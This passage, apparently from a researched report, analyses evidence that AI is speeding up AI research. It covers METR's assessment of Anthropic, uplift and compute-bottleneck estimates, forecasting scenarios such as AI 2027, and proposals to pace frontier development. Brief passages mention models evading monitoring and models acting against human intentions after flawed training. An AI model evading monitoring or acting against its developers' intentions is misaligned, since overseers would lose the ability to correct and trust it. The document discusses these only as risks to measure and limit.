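Cotra notes that the result is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In October, their average estimate was that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The figure comes from informal emoji polls on Slack, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

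### An estimate from code output

Kwa, whose team at METR introduced time horizons, estimated the uplift from what researchers produce instead of from how fast models improve. His starting point was the eightfold rise in code merged per engineer at Anthropic by the second quarter of 2026. If a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else in Cobb–Douglas form, and AI helps only with code, then

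researcher uplift = M^β

where M is the factor by which code output has grown and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M at 8 and β at one half, the uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa settled on one half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable.

Writing more code may be of little use if thinking and planning don't speed up too, so Kwa varied σ, which measures how easily extra code can substitute for other work.

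| σ | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (code replaces other work poorly) | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 (code replaces other work well) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes, because the eightfold output already reflects how researchers chose to spend their time. If extra code were of little use without other work, they would spend fewer hours coding and more on the work that was holding them back, so they could only have produced eight times as much code by coding more than 20 times as fast. If extra code were useless without an equal increase in everything else, code output could at most have doubled, so the eightfold rise rules out that extreme case. The stability is partly luck, because the uplift changes least when output has grown about 7.4-fold and would change more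 for much larger or smaller increases.

AI may also help less with the code that matters most. When Kwa allowed for this, the uplift fell to between 2.3 and 2.7. He names three plausible ways in which even that could be too high:

- AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. The middle value, 1.83, would cut the eightfold rise to 4.4 and the uplift to about 2.
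- Researchers may produce code that they would never have bothered to write by hand and that has little value. Kwa's examples from METR include a web page for watching long agent runs and a complete redo of a project's statistics for the sake of one check.
- Researchers may spend their time badly. Programming with AI can be fun, and some of the extra code may contribute nothing to research.

The true figure may also be higher, because the model leaves out any help from AI outside coding. If AI made the other half of the work just 1.3 times as productive, an uplift of 2.8 would become 3.2. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, though he says others at METR disagree.

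### Why the estimates differ

Part of the gap between 2.5 and 10 arises because the estimates cover different dates. Kwa used figures from the second quarter of 2026, while Cotra described October. Code output per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. If it kept growing at the second quarter's percentage rate, it would reach about 15 times the old level by the end of 2026, and Kwa's formula would give an uplift of almost 4.

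The rest comes from method. Kwa counts one kind of help, while Cotra starts from all the acceleration that AI may have caused and works backwards to the labour that would explain it. They also convert labour into progress differently. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

By Greenblatt's formula, with compute unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 speeds up research 1.77 times, and doubling the speed takes an uplift of about 3.5. But the formula covers only software progress. Training compute keeps growing at its old rate, so Cotra's first step, a doubling of overall progress, requires software to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. That takes an uplift of 5.3 to 7.4, even before ideas become harder to find.

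Doing the same arithmetic in reverse shows that METR's result may not require a tenfold uplift. An uplift of 4 would speed up software progress about 2.1 times and overall progress 1.6 to 1.8 times. The overall speedup is close to the 1.7 implied by METR's guess about AI's share, though this calculation leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

Both conversions also assume that computing power for experiments grew no faster than before. Tadepalli (2026) doubts this in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, because a company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas to test has a strong incentive to give them more computing power. He calculates that if Anthropic raised experiment compute in proportion to the uplift, AI's share of the acceleration would fall from METR's 80% to less than half. The required uplift would also fall, since labour and experiment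 compute would each have to grow only 2.5-fold beyond their old trends for software to improve 2.5 times as fast.

METR's finding that training compute didn't grow faster doesn't settle the question, because a company can give more of its computing power to experiments without enlarging its main training runs. Whether to credit AI with the extra experiments depends partly on definitions, since nobody would have needed so many without AI help. But the distinction matters a great deal for Cotra's chain, because it determines how productive we judge the researchers themselves to have become.

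### How far to trust the reports

In a trial that ran from February to June 2025, METR randomly decided whether experienced open-source developers could use AI on each task. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20%. Their error is still a reason to distrust people's sense of their own speed. The slowdown itself is almost no evidence about 2026, because the tools of that time are long out of date and most of the developers had little practice with them.

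METR began a new trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) explains why METR had concluded by the following February that the results were unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably removed the people AI helped most. METR also paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which changed who signed up. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, so METR couldn't measure the time they spent on each task.

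According to AI Futures, the later data showed developers working 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, though METR thought this estimate was too low. Participants in a METR survey reported an uplift of around 2x. Within about a year, the experimental results had changed from a slowdown to a speedup, but the best method for measuring the speedup had stopped working because people now valued the tools too much to work without them.

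Surveys inside AI companies have similar weaknesses. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about the risk from automated research. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also criticised the report for overlooking that research could speed up substantially before AI fully automated it.

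Outside forecasts had been much lower than METR's result. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. By Greenblatt's formula, that corresponds to an uplift of about 1.3 to 1.6, well below Kwa's estimate for the spring. Anthropic's published estimates rose during the year. In April it called its acceleration "well short of" a doubling, and in September, in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, it estimated a speed-up of 1.5 times or more. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the team's prior expectations don't seem to explain its conclusion.

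OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) provides a partial check from another company. It announces an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI warned that overall progress probably wouldn't rise as fast as its counts of code and experiments.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published on 18 November, showed more uneven results. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They did well at monitoring training runs, where there had been little data. They failed three-quarters of the time on complex programming for inference (running finished models).

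Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* on LessWrong that these data count against METR's conclusion. Lines of code per contributor at OpenAI had risen about eightfold, similar to the rise at Anthropic, and the use of coding agents had grown roughly tenfold since July. Yet the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. Grendel1209 reasons that if AI had doubled the pace at Anthropic, OpenAI should show a large effect too, because its models aren't far behind.

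This is good evidence against treating code as a measure of research. It is weaker evidence against a speed-up, because a count of experiments doesn't show how large or well chosen they are. The count would also stay flat if computing power limited the number of experiments, in which case AI could help only by improving them. That explanation would fit badly with the Anthropic researcher's statement that AI had led people to try far more ideas, unless Anthropic had given its researchers more computing power, as Tadepalli suspects.

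METR's conclusion covers only tasks that someone can specify clearly and grade. That includes much of AI research, such as making training code faster, but not choosing which question to pursue. If models improve mainly at gradable work, AECI could rise twice as fast while models' help with the rest of research grows more slowly. The measured doubling would then overstate how much the next generation of models will speed up research.

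### What the acceleration implies about the feedback loop

Davidson separates two conclusions that people may draw from METR's assessment. The first is that AI will fully automate AI research sooner. He thinks this clearly follows if one takes the assessment at face value, because AI already helps more than he had expected and is improving faster. The second is that progress will keep accelerating after full automation, which depends on the strength of each link in the loop.

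Tadepalli's objection applies to the first link, from capability to useful labour, which Davidson thinks the assessment strengthened most. If extra experiment compute explains half of the acceleration, useful labour grew by much less than Cotra's tenfold figure, and the same two years' worth of progress on the capability index produced less help with research.

Davidson soon weakened his claim about the second link, from labour to total research effort. On 12 November, he wrote that a doubled pace without faster compute growth rules out strong bottleneck views, on which extra labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. By 18 November, he wrote only that it counts against the most extreme of these views. The result doesn't test the more moderate view that computing power will cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. METR saw no sign of significant bottlenecks over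 the next twelve months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks. Even the argument against the extreme view assumes that compute for experiments kept growing at its old rate. If Anthropic expanded that compute faster as AI help increased, nobody has yet observed what more labour does alone.

The third link runs from research effort back to capability. Davidson notes that some of the recent acceleration came from progress getting easier, and his first version gave reinforcement learning as the example. His argument that a speed-up with little help from AI would also strengthen this link holds only if hiring and experiment compute didn't grow faster too. One of Anthropic's researchers named hiring and Tadepalli points to experiment compute, so either may have grown faster. If so, the doubled pace would come more from Anthropic's spending than from a stronger loop,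 and would last only as long as the company could keep increasing that spending at the faster rate.

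## What could hold acceleration back

AI can supply research labour in very large quantities, but research also needs other inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list three: people for tasks that AI can't do, data, and computing power, which companies use to run experiments, operate AI researchers and train models. A shortage of any of these could slow the feedback loop.

### Computing power for experiments

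AI researchers who have ten times as many ideas still have to test them on the chips their company owns. How much this slows them depends on whether better thinking can take the place of more experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the σ that Kwa varied for code. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, companies use σ% more computing power per researcher. Labor and computing power are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of one makes the other less useful. The Cobb–Douglas form that Cotra used sets σ equal to 1.

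A standard formula for research effort with labour L and computing power K, when both matter equally at the start, is

effort = (½·K^ρ + ½·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The table starts with K and L both at 1, then raises labour and leaves computing power fixed.

| Labour | Effort if σ = 2 (substitutes) | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 0.5 (complements) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
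| 10 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 266 | 32 | 1.998 |

If σ is 2, multiplying labour by ten more than quadruples effort, but if σ is 0.5, effort never quite doubles, no matter how many AI researchers the company runs.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out when software progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. If σ is above 1, the returns to research, r, only have to exceed 1. If σ equals 1, r has to be higher to make up for the fixed compute. With Greenblatt's exponents (0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute), it would have to exceed about 1.8. If σ is below 1, extra labour eventually stops helping, and growth keeps speeding up only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find. They find that fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have set off an explosion without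 AI.

One estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labor, uses 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The size of that shift implies a σ of 2.58, which makes computing power and labor good substitutes.

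Whitfill and Wu then tried a second model, in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models. Its experimental input is research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. More efficient algorithms don't increase this ratio, because developers also use them in the frontier run. With this model, they estimate σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

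The two results disagree because frontier AI models grew faster than computing power became cheaper. A unit of computing power became cheaper relative to an hour of work, but a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive. Labour's share of spending fell in both models. When companies spend a larger share on something that is getting cheaper, they are substituting it for labour, but when it is getting more expensive, they apparently can't do without it.

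Neither estimate is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no separate data on research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, so the second model's key input doesn't vary in the data. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate falls from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below 1, when they calculate the price of computing power differently.

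How far σ is below 1 may matter more than whether it is below 1. In the formula above, unlimited labour can multiply the original effort by at most 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). This limit is 2 if σ is 0.5, about 5 if σ is 0.7, and about 270 if σ is 0.89. In the last case, computing power would limit progress only after an enormous acceleration.

These ceilings support Davidson's view that the doubled pace at Anthropic counts against only the most extreme bottleneck claims. If computing power for training and experiments keeps to its old trend, software must improve about 2.5 times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. In the formula, if σ were 0.5, no amount of extra labour could achieve that. If σ were 0.7, nearly 12 times as much labour would be enough, which is close to the uplift Anthropic's staff reported in October. But with σ at 0.7, tripling the pace would take almost 200 times the original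 labour, and quadrupling it would be impossible. A company could therefore double its pace shortly before computing power stopped it from going much faster.

Researchers can get around a shortage of computing power by running smaller experiments. If results at a thousandth of full size reliably predict results at full size, the same chips can test a thousand ideas instead of one. Whitfill and Wu point out that this wouldn't change their conditions if the advantage stayed fixed, but AI systems doing research might become better than people at learning from small experiments.

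### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Small experiments are a poor guide if an algorithm's benefit appears only in large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that most past gains were of this kind. It compares the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced after 2017. The largest transformer in the comparison had only 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

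The advantage grows because the transformer's loss falls more steeply with compute. If the removable loss falls as C^(−a) for the old design and as C^(−b) for the new one, the saving in compute grows as

C^(1 − a/b)

If this exponent were one quarter, every ten-thousandfold increase in compute would make the saving ten times as large.

Gundlach and colleagues extended their measurements to the training runs of 2023. They estimate that moving from LSTMs to early transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352, and that Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more text, cut it by another factor of 3.7. Both benefits grew with scale. All the other improvements they examined contributed a combined factor of 2.6. The total is a factor of about 3,400, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic axis. At very small scale,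 a decade of algorithmic progress might have cut compute by a factor of only 20, less than the gain from better chips over the same period.

A better algorithm can resemble an emergent ability, because its benefit doesn't show up in small models. Gundlach and colleagues add that some algorithms might even make small models worse and large ones better. AI researchers limited to small experiments would discard such algorithms. This kind of emergence works against acceleration, because the gain doesn't arrive until more compute is available, however quickly someone has the idea.

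Suppose AI makes the search for algorithms ten times as fast while training compute keeps growing at its old rate. If half of algorithmic progress arrives only as compute grows, algorithms improve 5.5 times as fast. If the share is 88%, they improve only 2.1 times as fast.

These factors depend on a very long extrapolation from small models, and errors in the slopes could change their exact size. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total when Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the slopes by 25% in either direction. An earlier analysis of hundreds of published models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), concluded that changes in these slopes had contributed almost nothing. However, newer models in such data are usually also larger, so it is hard to separate gains over time from gains through scale. Gundlach and colleagues left out innovations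 since 2023, including reinforcement learning for reasoning.

The past share may not apply to a future with slower compute growth either. Developers whose training compute was growing about fourfold a year had good reason to look for methods that work best at large scale. With a fixed stock of chips, they would look for other methods, though nobody knows how many exist. Davidson notes that Anthropic's doubled pace is no evidence either way, because the company's training compute was still growing.

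### Waiting for results

Some steps take the same time however many researchers there are. Suppose a new generation of models takes six months, of which the main training run takes three. If AI makes all the other work ten times as fast, the cycle falls to 3.3 months and progress is 1.8 times as fast. Even if the other work took no time, progress would only double.

Developers can avoid part of this delay by updating an existing model instead of training a new one. Patel (2026) discussed this with OpenAI co-founder John Schulman and two other researchers, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill, in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. 张, in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, a Chinese summary of the conversation, reports O'Neill's example of Composer, Cursor's programming model. Every five hours, Cursor tests the latest version and releases it if it has improved. The three researchers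 expect the time between new models to shrink from about three months to a week, then a day, then an hour.

Frequent updates also have limits. O'Neill said that after hundreds of small updates, a model trained to imitate examples starts to lose general abilities. Reinforcement learning disturbs those abilities less, but for the same reason it adds little new knowledge. Millidge expects a base model to reach a point where further training hardly improves it, which is why developers eventually train a new one. More frequent updates may therefore speed up progress between base models without removing the wait for the next one.

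Tests in the physical world can take much longer than tests run on a computer. A new drug spends years in clinical trials, however quickly AI proposed it. Most AI research doesn't depend on such trials, so they delay the benefits of better models more than they delay the models themselves.

### Work that is hard to check

Reinforcement learning needs feedback on whether each attempt succeeded. Millidge thinks it works so well because the model learns only from whether its answer was right, whereas a model that learns from worked examples has to match every token of someone else's reasoning, including much that doesn't matter. That feedback is unavailable when nobody can judge the answer, and it can also come too slowly. A computer can check thousands of short programs in an hour, but if it takes a month to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing, a team that follows 100 directions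 at once gets feedback only 1,200 times a year.

O'Neill distinguishes research that has a clear, measurable goal from open-ended science, in which nobody can specify the goal beforehand. He gives the origin of GPT as an example. DeepMind was trying to reach general intelligence through games when Alec Radford of OpenAI chose to train a model to predict the next token of large amounts of text. In O'Neill's view, that choice came from human intuition rather than optimisation. If further progress needs another change of this size, AI systems that excel at improving the current method might be unable to find its replacement.

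The first direct tests support the distinction. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their CRUX project, frontier agents carried out open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it, which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected. These are early results, and the researchers plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

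How much AI can speed up research depends on how much of the work only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two ways better AI can help. It can do its existing tasks with less computing power, or it can take over tasks that previously needed people. Suppose people do a tenth of the work, and research needs all its tasks in fixed proportions. Then research can go at most ten times as fast, however efficient AI becomes. If a new ability lets AI take over half of the tasks people still do, the limit rises to twenty times. A jump in ability could therefore speed up research when greater efficiency alone could not.

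A tenfold limit also leaves room for much acceleration. Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill all found it credible that AI would make AI researchers ten times as productive within two years, although Schulman thinks poor judgement still holds models back in research and engineering. Much of AI research has a clear score to improve, so work that is hard to check is more likely to limit acceleration than to prevent it from starting.

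### Slower effects and longer forecasts

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and call AI a transformative technology, but they think its effects on society will come only as fast as people and organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor put forward this idea earlier in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, and argued that in fields where mistakes endanger people, the use of AI lags decades behind its invention.

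This view is compatible with acceleration on ECI or time horizons. A hospital may take years to adopt a model that helped its developer build the next one within weeks. Slow adoption would hold back AI research mainly by reducing AI companies' revenue, leaving them less to spend on chips. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat the obstacles as permanent. In medicine, they would ask what prevents more drug testing by computer simulation and how regulators could work differently.

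Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts the acceleration itself. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he said his main disagreement with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project was over a "software-only singularity". This would require AI systems to use a fixed pool of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data so much more efficiently that the loop continued through many orders of magnitude. It might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect this and gives it a 10 to 20% chance over the next three years. His median date for full automation is 2040.

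Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, and that weaknesses such as the large amount of data models need will then disappear as progress accelerates. But that reply assumes the acceleration that Erdil questions. If a shortage of data could stop AI from speeding up its own research, AI would have to overcome the shortage before progress could accelerate.

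Erdil's forecast still allows for rapid progress. He expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. Patel was surprised by how much the two agreed on. For example, both thought that even a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion calls for a serious plan.

### Deliberate limits

Companies or governments could also slow AI on purpose. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed within hours. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Trent (2026) points out that Amodei didn't ask companies to stop or to pause training, and suspects that slower progress would also protect the leading companies.

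*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as covering risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with employee-like access, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general.

Pachocki proposed a more specific mechanism the same month, in which companies would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. They would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached an agreed milestone.

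Kaplan welcomed the idea but sees three problems with loss as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets them out:

- Because loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning, a limit would stop GPT-4.5, with a capability score of 137, before the stronger o3.
- Companies could change their training in ways that make the loss look worse without weakening the model.
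- A limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would therefore also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic had already begun to publish related figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, including how much of its research is done by AI and how it divides its computing power.

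A limit on how capable models may be doesn't by itself slow the research behind them. Lorica relays Anthropic's warning that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. If they did, the next models after the limit was lifted would incorporate months of improvements at once, causing a one-off jump in capability.

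## What a process of acceleration would look like

If AI keeps taking over more of the research that improves it, the change should come in stages. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes these stages in the most detail. It is a month-by-month scenario about an imaginary company, OpenBrain, that builds AI models to speed up its own research. Kokotajlo and his colleagues meant it as a prediction and thought 2027 the single most likely year for these events, though their median dates were somewhat later.

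The scenario gives a figure, m, for how many times as fast algorithms improve with AI help. It assumes that algorithms supply about half of ordinary progress, and that computing power supplies the rest and keeps growing at its usual rate. Overall progress is therefore about (m + 1)/2 times as fast.

| Date in the scenario | What AI does | Algorithms improve | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
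| Early 2026 | Helps with coding | 1.5 times as fast | 1.25 |
| January 2027 | Most of the coding | 3 times | 2 |
| March 2027 | All of the coding | 4 times | 2.5 |
| June 2027 | Most of the research | 10 times | 5.5 |
| September 2027 | Nearly everything, while people set the direction | 50 times | 25.5 |

As long as AI helps only with coding, outsiders can see most of what matters, because OpenBrain sells its model and rivals soon offer similar ones. Only insiders can estimate how much time the models save, and they may misjudge it, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did.

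By the time AI does most of the coding, OpenBrain no longer sells its best model. The only people who know what it can do are the team that built it, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen US officials, and Chinese spies. Outsiders see cheaper versions of an older model and turmoil in the job market for junior programmers. At OpenBrain, every researcher manages a team of AIs. In March, 200,000 copies of the newest model do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, yet algorithms improve only four times as fast as normal. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) explains that even if coding were about 100 times as fast, researchers would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run, and interpret the results.

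In June, OpenBrain's researchers find another week's worth of progress each morning. When they suggest an idea, the AIs often reply that they tested it three weeks ago. People still contribute, and research would slow by half without them. The public sees months of internal progress in a single day in July, when OpenBrain releases a smaller model that is still better than its typical employee.

By September the staff can barely follow the research, and they relate to the AIs much as a board of directors relates to its company. Large physical effects come later still. In *50* (2026), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, co-author Eli Lifland dates the rapid build-up of robots that make more robots to 2028.

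Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated how fast the last stages would go by first asking how long people would need to make the same advances without AI, on a fixed stock of chips. They estimated 4 years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, which can do the job of the best human researcher faster and cheaply. An AI vastly better than any researcher would take another 19 years, and superintelligence 95 more. They then estimated that these four kinds of AI would speed up algorithmic progress by factors of 5, 25, 250 and 2,000. If the speedup grows by a constant percentage as the work advances, the three steps take about five months, three and a half months and two months, so 118 years of human research would take less than a year. The inputs are largely judgement, and even assuming a superhuman coder arrived in March 2027, their 80% interval for superintelligence ran from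 June 2027 to after 2100.

### How the forecasts have moved

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, replaced its forecasting model at the end of 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) acknowledges that the old model wrongly assumed that software improvements don't get harder to find. The old model also overestimated how much AI would help before it could do all the coding. These and other changes moved the model's central date for a superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031.

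The new model has three stages. In the first, AI becomes an Automated Coder, meaning a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The second automates "research taste", the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results, and ends with a superhuman AI researcher. In the third, AI improves itself without human researchers.

The third stage speeds up if research taste improves faster than ideas become harder to find. In the median simulation it doesn't, and each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving. The doublings became shorter in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they shortened at least as quickly as in the model behind *AI 2027*. In the project's model, a self-sustaining acceleration was therefore possible but less likely than not, at least from software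 alone.

The forecasts then moved earlier again. Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder had been around the start of 2030. By April 2026 it had moved to mid-2028, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). In August 2026 his median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

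The largest revision followed METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpreted METR's figures to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which they concluded was five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

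The scenario's own conversion suggests a smaller lead. A speed-up of 1.7 requires algorithms to improve 2.4 times as fast, which OpenBrain achieves around January 2027, only two or three months after METR's measurement. On METR's figures, real models were already speeding up research more than the scenario had predicted, even though they were less capable than predicted. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measured progress was about 65% of the predicted pace, and they raised this to about 75% by July.

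Most of the methods in the November update gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028 for the superhuman AI researcher. These methods are not fully independent, because several use Anthropic's own reports and all rely most on METR's assessment. The earliest date, February 2027, came from keeping only the simulations in which the speed-up had reached 1.7 by November. In August, even the most aggressive version of the model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, had given that less than a 4% chance. A surprise this large may mean that the model is wrong, in which case the few matching simulations are a poor guide to what comes next. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates became later.

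Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Others expect a longer wait. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thinks people should have changed their forecasts months earlier. In the AXRP interview, released in August but recorded months earlier, Lifland gave a median of two years from an Automated Coder to superintelligence, with a 20% chance of ten years or more. The interview predates his November forecast, but his uncertainty about this last stage contrasts with the nine months it takes in the scenario.

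METR's 2025 pilot study, conducted with the Forecasting Research Institute, recorded what 18 forecasters expected before any of this evidence. Eight had experience in AI or AI forecasting, and ten were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting world events. The median estimate of the chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029 was 20% among the AI experts and 8% among the superforecasters. When METR asked them to suppose that AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects, the medians rose to 20.5% and 18%, which removed most of the disagreement between the groups. The AI experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

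Anthropic's doubled pace doesn't meet that threshold. The forecasters had to judge a full two-year period ending before 2029, and the last such period begins in January 2027. If the pace were twice the 2018–2024 average at the start of that period and rose steadily to four times the average by the end, it would just qualify. The sample was small, and answers to some questions differed by several orders of magnitude.

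### Four courses that start alike

Suppose that some measure of capability, such as the time horizon, used to double every six months. Four things might now happen:

- A one-off jump adds two doublings over the first year, mostly in the early months, and progress then returns to its old speed.
- The speed doubles and stays there.
- Progress follows an S-curve, speeding up until the end of the first year and then slowing as it approaches a limit.
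- The first doubling takes 3.5 months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before.

The table shows how many doublings each course has achieved.

| Months | Old trend | One-off jump | Lasting higher speed | S-curve | Shrinking doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
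| 24 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 7.9 | 11.0 |
| 36 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 9.7 | no finite value |

During the first year, the four new courses never differ by more than about 0.6 doublings. METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans 3.6 doublings, so measuring a few models wouldn't be enough to distinguish the courses. By month 36, capability has grown 256-fold on the course with a one-off jump and 4,096-fold on the course with a lasting increase in speed. The formula for shrinking doubling times reaches infinity in month 35, so some limit would have to slow growth before then.

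The S-curve is the hardest to recognise. After two years it still matches the lasting increase in speed, even though it has been slowing for a year. A real acceleration could also follow the last column for some time before a shortage of computing power or ideas turned it into an S-curve.

When METR reported, Anthropic's capability index had been rising about twice as fast as before for roughly a year, which corresponds to the row for month 12. That is good evidence that the old trend did not continue, but it can't distinguish among the other four courses.

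### Continuous or abrupt

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* begins with a 2008 debate about whether the approach to superintelligence would be smooth. Robin Hanson, arguing against Yudkowsky, expected a gradual process like the Industrial Revolution, with each invention helping people make others over decades.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) developed the gradual view in *Takeoff speeds*. He argued that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody would probably build a slightly worse version of human-level AI first. That version would transform the world, so the most capable AI would arrive in an economy that its predecessors had already sped up.

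AI Impacts quotes Christiano's test for a "slow takeoff": world output has to double within a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, which is slow compared with doubling in one year but several times faster than the world economy has grown in recent decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had used "slow takeoff" for a process lasting decades or centuries, so a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense could finish while one in Bostrom's sense was still in its early stages.

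Yudkowsky, by contrast, expects a phase transition around the point where AI reaches human level, according to the summary of the dispute in *MIRI Conversations Technology Forecasting and Gradualism*. He thinks the years before that point may look little like what follows. The word "discontinuity" can misrepresent this view. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* reports that Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares usually finds the label attached to misinterpretations of his own position. A process can be continuous and still be too fast for anyone to respond to, as in the last column of the table or in a reactor whose prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction alone.

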